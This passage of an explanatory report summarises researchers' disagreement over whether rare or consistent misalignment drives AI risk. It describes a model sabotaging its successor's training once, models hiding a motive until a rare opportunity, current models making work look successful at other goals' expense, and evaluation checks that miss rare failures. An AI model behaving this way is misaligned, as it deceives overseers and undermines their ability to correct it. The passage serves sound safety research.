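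Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the researchers who replied, disagreed with the third claim. Cotton-Barratt thinks most of the risk comes from AI systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. A catastrophe on that scale might well require a long effort that survives people's attempts to stop it, and a system that misbehaves only once in a billion actions seems less likely to sustain such an effort.

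But Cotton-Barratt also thought that rare, severe misalignment could make a world with consistently misaligned systems significantly more likely. For example, a mostly aligned model that helps train its successor might sabotage the work once and leave the successor with bad goals. Cotton-Barratt suggested that the disagreement may depend on whether rare misalignment more than doubles the chance of such a world. If it does, eliminating rare misalignment would remove more than half of that risk. Cotton-Barratt guessed that it doesn't, but was not confident.

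Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned the first claim by asking whether it would also be true of human slaves. Enslaved people may do what their owners intend on almost every occasion without sharing their owners' goals. A model that behaves well on nearly all inputs could likewise have a hidden motive that affects its behavior only when a rare opportunity arises. If so, the line between rare and consistent misalignment is less clear, because a model could always have a bad goal but almost never act on it.

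Other researchers disagree about the first two claims. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes that current models are well aligned. It describes a fairly general tendency among them to try to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of other goals, but doesn't interpret this as deliberate sabotage or a coherent plan.

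Evaluators could find such a general tendency by carefully checking ordinary work, although failures are harder to notice when a model makes its work look successful. If Subramani is right, a model could pass almost all of these checks while most of the extreme risk remained in situations the checks never covered.
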